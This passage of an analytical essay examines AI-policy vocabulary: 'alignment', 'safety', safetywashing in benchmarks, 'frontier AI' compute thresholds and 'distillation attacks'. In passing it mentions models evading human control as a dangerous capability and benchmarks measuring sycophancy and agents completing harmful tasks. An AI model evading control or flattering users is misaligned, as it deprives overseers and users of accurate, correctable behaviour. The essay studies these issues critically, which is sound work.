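The 83.1% figure is evidence of a divide but probably exaggerates its size. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Under their definitions, an author from one group could never have written a paper with an author from the other, because the joint paper would count in both records. The comparison must therefore include authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the total. Writing a paper together also makes two authors' records more alike, so some of the similarity between coauthors is automatic. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among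 authors at random, which does not correct for this effect.

Their other measures show a smaller gap. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors, compared with 21.5% after the labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in their own field. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two communities, compared with 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network.

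The study cannot show that the word "alignment" caused the divide. It sorted papers by their vocabulary, with "human feedback" and "honesty" on the safety list and "stereotyping" and "algorithmic bias" on the ethics list, so two researchers who studied much the same problem in different words could be counted in opposite groups. Co-authorship also does not show whether researchers read each other's work. To measure the word's effect, researchers would need a test such as comparing how reviewers rate the same proposal when it is described as work on "alignment" and when it is described as work on "bias".

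### Aligned with whom?

Soares and Fallenstein introduced the phrase "aligned with human interests" and then shortened it to "aligned". The short form leaves out whose interests count, which matters whenever people disagree.

At least four groups had an interest in how InstructGPT behaved. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases. Most of the requests came from customers, whom OpenAI had chosen from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The people who used the customers' products might want something different. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be good for the users.

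A reward model has to combine such preferences into a single score, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model would then predict that people are indifferent, although every labeller has a definite preference.

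When preferences split into a majority and a minority, the score favours the majority. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose preferences perhaps deserve more weight. But they had only one labeller judge most comparisons, to save money, which made such disagreements hard to see.

Russell rejects the idea that alignment means finding one set of values for everyone. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he said that nobody he knows in the field believes there is "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine. Even so, somebody has to decide what a system does when its user asks for something that would hurt another person. Askell and colleagues observe that an assistant that refuses to help a user build a bomb is to that extent unaligned with that user.

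In practice the developer makes most of these decisions. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic counts it as a failure if the model gives in to a harmful system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually written by the business that deploys the model. Most people would want a model to resist harmful instructions, but a model that does so is following its developer's rules over its customer's wishes. Askell and colleagues wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. A lab could begin by reporting whether a model is aligned with its users, with the businesses that deploy it or with the lab's own rules.

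## “Safety”: which harms the word covers

"Safety" has no settled scope in AI. A lab that says it has made a model safer could mean that the model insults fewer people, or that it gives less help to someone making nerve gas. Anyone who funds safety research, writes a safety law or designs a safety test therefore has to decide which harms to count.

### A simple definition and two narrower ones

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but argue that the field often works with a narrower concept.

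Some researchers and organisations restrict safety to catastrophes that future systems might cause. In 2021, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research in machine learning with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in designed systems, estimating the risks and reducing them. Research that counts as safety work under one definition may not count under another.

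| Research | Preventing harm from AI | Preventing future catastrophes | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Detecting unusual inputs to a system already in use | Inside | Outside, unless it also helps with future systems | Inside |
| Reducing racial bias in existing systems | Inside | Outside | Inside only if it uses engineering methods |
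| Justice for people an AI system has already harmed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Using AI to create new forms of political representation | Outside | Outside | Outside |

As the last two rows show, even the simple definition excludes AI research that pursues justice or human flourishing without trying to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simple definition partly because it explains what the field's projects have in common. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material. A definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions separates two problems with the same cause.

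They also argue that the simple definition would lead to less harm. They imagine three research communities, each organised around a different definition. The two with narrower definitions automatically give low priority to some useful projects and leave some useful experts out of policy discussions. This argument is weaker, because they stipulate that the community with the simple definition ranks projects by how much harm each should prevent. A community that could do this well would be almost guaranteed to succeed. Real funders who adopted the simple definition might still favour whatever was fashionable or easy to measure.

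The same problem affects their reply to people who fear that catastrophic risks would lose priority. They answer that work on those risks would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. But nobody has a reliable way to compare a small chance of catastrophe with the everyday harm of a biased hiring system. Their evidence that the field uses a narrow concept consists of quotations, which show that the narrow usage exists but not how much money or attention follows it.

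### Whether the meaning has narrowed or widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has become broader. In safety science, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and industrial standards for electronic safety equipment use a similar definition. AI safety now also covers different kinds of harm, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and milder ones, such as effects on users' moods. The paper calls this "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. One of Haslam's examples is "bullying", which once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children and now also covers adults who shun a colleague.

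Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard a focus on human extinction as a narrowing of AI safety, while Fearnley and Habli count its inclusion as a widening, because safety engineers did not traditionally deal with it. Both descriptions can be accurate because they have different starting points. But Fearnley and Habli mostly compare how engineers and AI researchers use "safety", which cannot show that either group changed its usage. They acknowledge in a footnote that their account mixes change over time with differences between fields. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so extinction was probably not a later addition to its meaning.

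Fearnley and Habli attribute the broader meaning of "safety" mainly to the technology. Unlike a nuclear plant's control system, a chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people. This is a plausible reason for the word to cover more harms than it used to, whatever companies wanted it to mean.

### Responsibility and accountability in company documents

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "responsibility" and "accountability", and analysed the top 25 results for each company. Most of the 75 documents were blog-style updates and opinion pieces.

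The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading texts closely for what they state, imply and omit, and for whom they present as having authority. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Metaphors", by testing it on samples. One of the two then applied the list to every document.

De and colleagues found that the companies described responsibility for future safety as shared with users, governments and outside experts. Google, for instance, discussed users who trust an AI system more than they should. The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame". Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as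 possible".

The companies listed many risks, from biased output to bioweapons. This complicates Harding and Kirk-Giannini's picture of a field preoccupied with catastrophe, at least in the labs' public writing.

De and colleagues searched for pages containing "responsibility", which may partly explain why they found frequent talk of it. But they also searched for "accountability", which makes the vagueness on that subject more significant.

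A bigger limitation is that the study has no comparison group. Carmakers, hospitals and charities may be just as vague on their websites about who answers for harm. Contracts, statutes and courts usually settle that question, so a company's blog is a poor place to look. To show that AI labs are unusual, researchers would need to apply the same codes to similar documents from another industry.

Interpretive readings are hard to test. Anthropic compared evaluating AI models to monitoring radiation at nuclear plants and flight-testing new aircraft. De and colleagues read such comparisons as a way to legitimise corporate authority, but another reader could see them as an argument for outside inspectors, since governments license both nuclear plants and aircraft. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings do not generalise, and suggest surveys and experiments on how audiences understand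 the documents.

Their complaint also depends on a broad definition of safety that includes accountability, transparency and equitable access. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, holding a company to account for past harm is mainly a matter of justice, so a lab could work hard on safety in that sense without saying who should compensate the victims.

### "Ethics" and "safety" at OpenAI

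*Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted the words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer, whose job title at Uber had included the word.

Mentions of "ethics" and related words peaked at seven in 2024, when the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. "Alignment" hardly appeared until 2019 and reached 57 mentions in 2022. OpenAI also labeled its articles loosely. By July 2025 it had tagged 52 research articles "ethics and safety", but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text. It first tagged a 2023 article "safety and alignment" and later listed it under "safety" alone.

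Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and they call this ethics-washing. The counts clearly show that OpenAI prefers the word "safety", but not that it abandoned "ethics", which was rare throughout the decade and most common in 2024. The annual counts are also totals, which would rise if OpenAI published more. Ethics-washing normally means using ethical language to protect a company's reputation, so the term fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI hardly uses that language. A study of whether OpenAI's vocabulary serves that purpose would need to examine its use of "safety".

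Ethics words were more common in OpenAI's research, appearing in 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and co-authors expect such language. That may be part of the explanation, but research papers are also usually much longer than web articles, so any uncommon word is more likely to appear at least once.

Word counts can also combine different senses of a word. "Policy" was common on OpenAI's website in 2017 and 2018, but mostly in its reinforcement learning sense, the rule by which a program chooses its actions. By 2023 it more often referred to company rules or government. Wilfley and colleagues caught this by looking at the surrounding phrases. It is harder to catch relevant articles that a word count misses, such as one about unfair treatment of job applicants that never mentions ethics.

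### Deskilling and addiction

A harm may also receive little attention, whatever it is called. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that this has happened to chatbot addiction and to deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill that people leave to AI.

Researchers searched technical reports, system cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords related to different harms, and checked by hand whether each match had the relevant meaning. The documents covered seven series of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and those for addiction were "addiction", "addictive", "over-reliance", "dopamine" and "dependence". Discrimination and hate speech had been a concern from the start, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years, but deskilling and addiction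 received very little.

They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of some 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 (about 12%) concerned AI safety, and only ten concerned threats to cognition or mental health. Over the whole period, they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the method exaggerates it. A literal search for "over-reliance" misses "overreliance", and none of the deskilling keywords would find a paper that described the problem as a loss of critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study whose title matches none of those keywords. There were too many conference papers to check by hand. The choice of conferences also matters, because research on how people use computers often appears elsewhere. One study they cite, on critical thinking among office workers,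 came from a leading human-computer interaction conference that they did not search.

Labs have also studied these harms outside their model documentation. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The study is evidence that OpenAI knew of the concern, but not that it tests new models for these harms.

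Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, though they say the list relies heavily on their own perception. Laws already cover discrimination and illegal content. A tester can identify a slur in a single response, while the loss of a skill may take months to notice. Companies also have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. The difficulty of measurement could explain much of the pattern without any corporate influence, since university researchers also prefer problems they can measure.

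The evidence that these harms are widespread is still limited. In one study, doctors who had regularly used AI assistance during colonoscopies did worse without it. In another, with 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the code less well. But many of the studies rely on self-reports from a single point in time, which cannot separate the effects of chatbots from problems that people already had. This is a reason to do more research on deskilling and addiction, but that research is less likely to happen if funders do not see them as safety problems.

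### Safetywashing

Even when researchers agree on which harms count, a model's safety score may mostly reflect its general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead use the word for companies' practice of talking about safety while resisting effective regulation.

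To check a safety benchmark for this problem, researchers run many models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then find the weighted combination of those scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This gives each model a single capability score, which they can compare with its score on the safety benchmark.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is a common way to compare two sets of scores. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add to 4. For *n* models, ρ is 1 minus six times that sum divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

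Ren and colleagues tested dozens of open models. Their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. These included tests of truthfulness and of how well people liked a model's answers. Tests of bias had weaker correlations. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

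*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, but that one could judge it less safe because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer for people who rely on it, even if it improved only because it was larger. The correlation casts doubt on claims that dedicated safety work caused the improvement, but it doesn't rule them out. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, and a comparison across models cannot separate the two effects.

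Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between safety and capability can depend on how researchers calculate the safety score. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and classifies each as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Other possible scores include specificity, which is the share of safe records that the model classifies as safe, and balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on safe and unsafe records.

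| Score from the same R-Judge answers | Result for always answering "unsafe" | ρ with a general knowledge test (MMLU) | ρ with a graduate science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Judging by F1 leads to the conclusion that R-Judge mostly tracks capability, but judging by specificity leads to the opposite conclusion. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models with valid results. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69.

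The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It had the second-lowest score on graduate science questions, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing from trying and failing, so incompetence may account for some of the model's apparent safety.

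Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge with seven models (ρ = −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (ρ = 0.02). They ran each model only once per benchmark, and the models are now old, so the rankings are a poor guide to current products. F1's weakness, however, is arithmetic and does not depend on which models are tested.

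Safety work can still be effective. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than gains in capability would predict. A lab can show such an effect by comparing the same model before and after safety training. If it publishes only rising scores across model generations, readers may misunderstand accurate numbers, as smokers did with the tar readings for "light" cigarettes.

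### The British and American institutes

Governments have also changed their use of the word. Fearnley and Habli recount that the British government's AI Safety Institute originally defined safety broadly, listing psychological effects, manipulation, influence on democracy, biased output and systemic discrimination among the relevant properties.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. Both statements could be true only if bias had been a small part of the institute's work in practice, however it defined safety.

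In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The earlier institute had said its purpose was to help people understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The new centre was to develop voluntary standards with companies and test for "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. Another task, opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies, is trade policy and falls outside even the simple definition of AI safety.

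Both governments dropped "safety" but kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks. Labs also emphasise these risks in their own documents, but the overlap does not show that labs asked for the new names.

"Security" is a narrower word than "safety". De and colleagues quote a distinction in which security means protection from deliberate threats and safety means protection from any situation likely to cause harm. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud is a security problem. No one is attacking a lonely person who becomes dependent on a chatbot, so an institute for AI security has less obvious reason to study that case.

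### The case for a narrow meaning

Fearnley and Habli do not take a side on whether "safety" should be broad, but they report several arguments for keeping it narrow, one of which concerns expertise. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety to the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asked readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had lost their jobs. Inspectors who understand dangerous machinery have no special knowledge of hiring. Similarly, someone who can tell whether a model would help make a virus may know little about democracy.

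A broad category can also hide how severe different harms are. Suppose a safety test has 95 prompts that invite offensive language and five that ask for help with a biological weapon. One model fails ten of the first kind and none of the second, so it scores 90%. Another fails two of the first kind and all five of the second, so it scores 93%. The second model looks safer, although most people would consider it far more dangerous.

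The third argument is about priorities. After the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". If every value counts as safety, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first, or notice when protecting one value damages another. Safety engineers already have a method that requires such decisions, called a safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to specify the harms and how much risk is acceptable.

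These are good reasons for an institute with limited staff to have a narrow remit. But Albergotti's comparison works because American workers can take complaints of discrimination to a different agency. No comparable agency covers deskilling, so if safety institutes leave it out, perhaps nobody will study it systematically.

A narrow meaning of "safety" is riskier in an advertisement than in a remit. A parent who reads that a chatbot is "safe" will probably assume it will not harm a child's schoolwork or mood, even if the company tested only for weapons and illegal content. Fearnley and Habli recommend that people state what they mean by safety. For a lab, this would mean listing the harms it tested for, giving a separate result for each, and naming the important harms it did not test for.

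## “Frontier AI” and “distillation attack”: laboratory terms in government

California's AI safety law applies to "frontier models", a term that labs and policy researchers popularised in 2023. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, although the word "frontier" suggests one of the most advanced in the world. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of "distillation attacks", meaning they had trained their models on its model's output without permission. US security agencies later made the same charge in slightly different words.

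### The 2023 paper

It is unclear who first used the term "frontier AI". In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and his colleagues applied it to models that roughly matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones and differed from other models in scale, design or abilities. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based a proposal for new laws on the term.

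Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, and a ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Type of employer | Affiliations (some authors listed several) |
|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI (4 authors), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft (1), Cohere For AI (1) |
| Policy institutes and foundations | Centre for the Governance of AI (4), Center for a New American Security (2), and one each from the Brookings Institution, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Convergence Analysis, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation and Collective Intelligence Project |
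| Universities and research institutes | Toronto (2), Harvard (2), and one each from Cambridge, Virginia, Washington, UCLA and the Vector Institute |
| Law firm | Akin Gump (2) |

The paper defined frontier AI models as very capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues argued for special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed registration, safety standards and possible licensing.

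Their definition does not fit the word "frontier" very well. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, an online guide for people who write about AI policy, points out that the word suggests the few most advanced models at a given time, whereas the paper's definition depends on danger. If an outdated model could still help a novice make a virus in 2030, the paper's definition would count it as a frontier model even though it was far behind the most advanced ones. Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of what AI can do. That would have matched the word better, and regulators would not have had to judge how dangerous a model was before deciding whether the rules applied to it.

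### The Frontier Model Forum and the British summit

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum later in July 2023. The White House also used the term that month, in a document on the labs' voluntary commitments. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the AI Safety Institute. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes "frontier AI models" as central to the summit that Britain held in November.

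The British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" than the paper's, and does not mention danger. Officials therefore encountered the term with at least two meanings within about four months. By the following year it had become a general heading for regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses duties that governments could place on "frontier AI developers", and cites the EU's AI Act among its examples, although the Act's category is general-purpose AI.

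### Why policy writers chose it

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* notes that "frontier" tends to appeal to people in Washington, at least to Democrats, and mentions John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. The word suggests discovery and innovation, which the guide assumes is partly why the Frontier Model Forum chose it. The guide also warns that people who use the industry's term may seem more sympathetic to industry. By default it prefers "advanced AI", which is plain and neutral, though writers would have to define it.

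One person told the guide's author that "frontier" recalled American expansion and colonialism. Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh made this objection at length in a 2024 article that urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". The comparison has some force, because people already lived beyond the American frontier, and labs built their models partly from the work of writers who had never offered it to them. But the image alone seems unlikely to change what a regulator does. A stronger objection is that "frontier" describes an achievement, so using it as a legal category flatters the models it covers. The nearest equivalent in the EU's AI Act, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is not flattering.

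### What the number does

| Source | Term | What puts a model in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier AI model | It could have abilities that seriously threaten public safety |
| British government, 2023 | Frontier AI | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Frontier model | It is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
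| New York, RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Frontier model | Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, or its developer distilled it from such a model using over $5 million of computing |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Its abilities match those of the most advanced models, which regulators presume above 10²⁵ operations |

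California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble the California law more closely. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A rule of thumb for language models puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

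6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be at nine times the EU's threshold, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, unless it could show that the model did not pose such risks. The same model would fall 10% short of California's threshold for a frontier model. But California also counts the computation used to refine a model after its initial training. Another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of refinement would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model, whether or not the refinement had made it more dangerous.

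California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Only a "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. McDermott's renaming test applies here. If legislators replaced "frontier model" throughout the statute with "model G0034" but kept the two numerical thresholds and the list of duties, every company would have the same obligations.

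Anderljung and colleagues gave the figure of 10²⁶ only as an example, in the appendix of the 2023 paper, and had no "definite recommendation". They liked a computation threshold because it was simple and objective, and because a developer could tell before training whether a model would exceed it. They also suggested exempting models below the figure, so that small companies and universities training them could be sure the rules did not apply. That much computation would have cost roughly $100 million or more. President Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later, as California did in 2025. New York's bill used both the figure and the $100 million. The match suggests that the paper was influential, though officials may have reached the same round numbers from other advice.

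The word "frontier" suggests a category that moves with the technology, but a fixed threshold changes only when legislators amend it, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve. Suppose developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, so a new model with the same dangerous abilities would fall outside the law. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. If labs keep spending more on training, models well behind the leaders will also exceed 10²⁶ operations and count as frontier models.

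The word "frontier" may still have affected which laws people proposed, because it draws attention to a handful of the largest models. A legislator who starts from that term will naturally look for a measure of size. One who starts from "high-risk systems" might ask what a model is for, and would be more likely to include a small program that screens job applicants. This is speculation, because nobody has compared what legislators draft when they start from different terms.

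### Duties for the companies that promoted the term

The labs that promoted "frontier AI" helped define a category that consists largely of themselves, unlike the motor clubs that promoted "jaywalker", which wanted other people to change their behaviour. Laws in California and New York now place duties on companies in that category, which counts against the suspicion that the term was only a way to avoid regulation.

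Regulating frontier AI could still favour the leading companies. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licences might concentrate power in the companies that received them. They also warned that governments' need for technical expertise, which the leading companies tend to have, could let the industry bend rules to its own advantage, a problem known as regulatory capture. Both warnings are more convincing when applied to the licences the paper discussed than to Senate Bill 53, which lets a company train and release a model without permission. The law also does not burden small rivals, since a start-up that stays below the threshold has no duties as a frontier developer.

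The more likely advantages for the labs are less direct. California's law largely requires plans that the biggest developers were already writing, so they have to do little extra to comply. Legislators who think of AI regulation as frontier regulation may also spend less time on harms from ordinary products. Anderljung and colleagues did not intend this, and wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems as well.

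### Anthropic and "distillation attacks"

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. A lab might have its largest model answer a million questions and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the answers. New York's legislators used "knowledge distillation" in this neutral sense when they extended the RAISE Act to distilled models.

Anthropic's blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. According to the post, the labs generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its limits on where people may use Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily produce. If the accusation is right, the sign of distillation is the coordination between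 accounts rather than the activity of any one of them.

Computer scientists were writing about "model extraction attacks" by 2016, and Google's threat-intelligence team used "distillation attacks" in February 2026, before Anthropic's post later that month. In security research, an "attack" is any method of getting past a system's protections, and researchers routinely attack their own systems, whereas in everyday English the word means an act of aggression. Anthropic's post also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and noted that labs routinely distill their own models, but the headline mentioned neither point.

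News reports could make the charge sound more serious than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Chinese labs had allegedly "violated corporate law", but the passage it quoted from Anthropic mentioned only terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking a company's terms is normally a matter of contract.

### The agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

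Anthropic had written of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, and the advisory's title uses both "industrial-scale" and "campaigns". The agencies avoided "attack" in the title and summary. They wrote of "malicious" distillation and acknowledged that distillation was "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". The trade press restored the stronger word. eSecurity Planet used it in the headline *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and Townsend (2026) used it in quotation marks in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

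Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as written cannot all be right. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Training on its output requires no fraudulent account and takes nothing "restricted" or "proprietary". These errors suggest that the agencies did not always separate forbidden distillation from the ordinary kind, though they do not clear the companies, since most of the models listed were available only under their developers' terms.

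Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. It is a standard technique, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts and disguised traffic. Comparing distillation to theft goes too far, however, because the American labs still have their models. They lose some of their lead and the sales that depend on it. The labs also do not use the word "attack" for how they trained their own models, although they used a great deal of other people's writing, often without asking.

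The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development is harder to check, because outsiders would need to know what each company trained on and how well its models would have done without distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The choice of word affects which remedies seem natural. A company can respond to a breach of contract by closing the account or suing, but calling the breach an attack makes deception seem fair. The agencies recommended that labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training material. Honest customers would get altered answers too. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers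 and 99,760 honest customers, so about 82% of those receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong. A lab could reduce the harm by altering answers only when it had several independent signs of distillation, but a customer who received a subtly worse answer would be unlikely to notice and complain.

"Unauthorised distillation" would be more accurate than "distillation attack" or "malicious distillation". The labs object to the lack of authorisation, which anyone with the terms of service and the account records could check. "Malicious" describes a motive, and a company that copies a rival to save money may not wish it harm.

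### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). On September 29 he signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

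AI researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in a 2014 book, and OpenAI used it in 2023 in writing about governing future systems. The order gives it a much wider meaning. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including an email program's spam filter.

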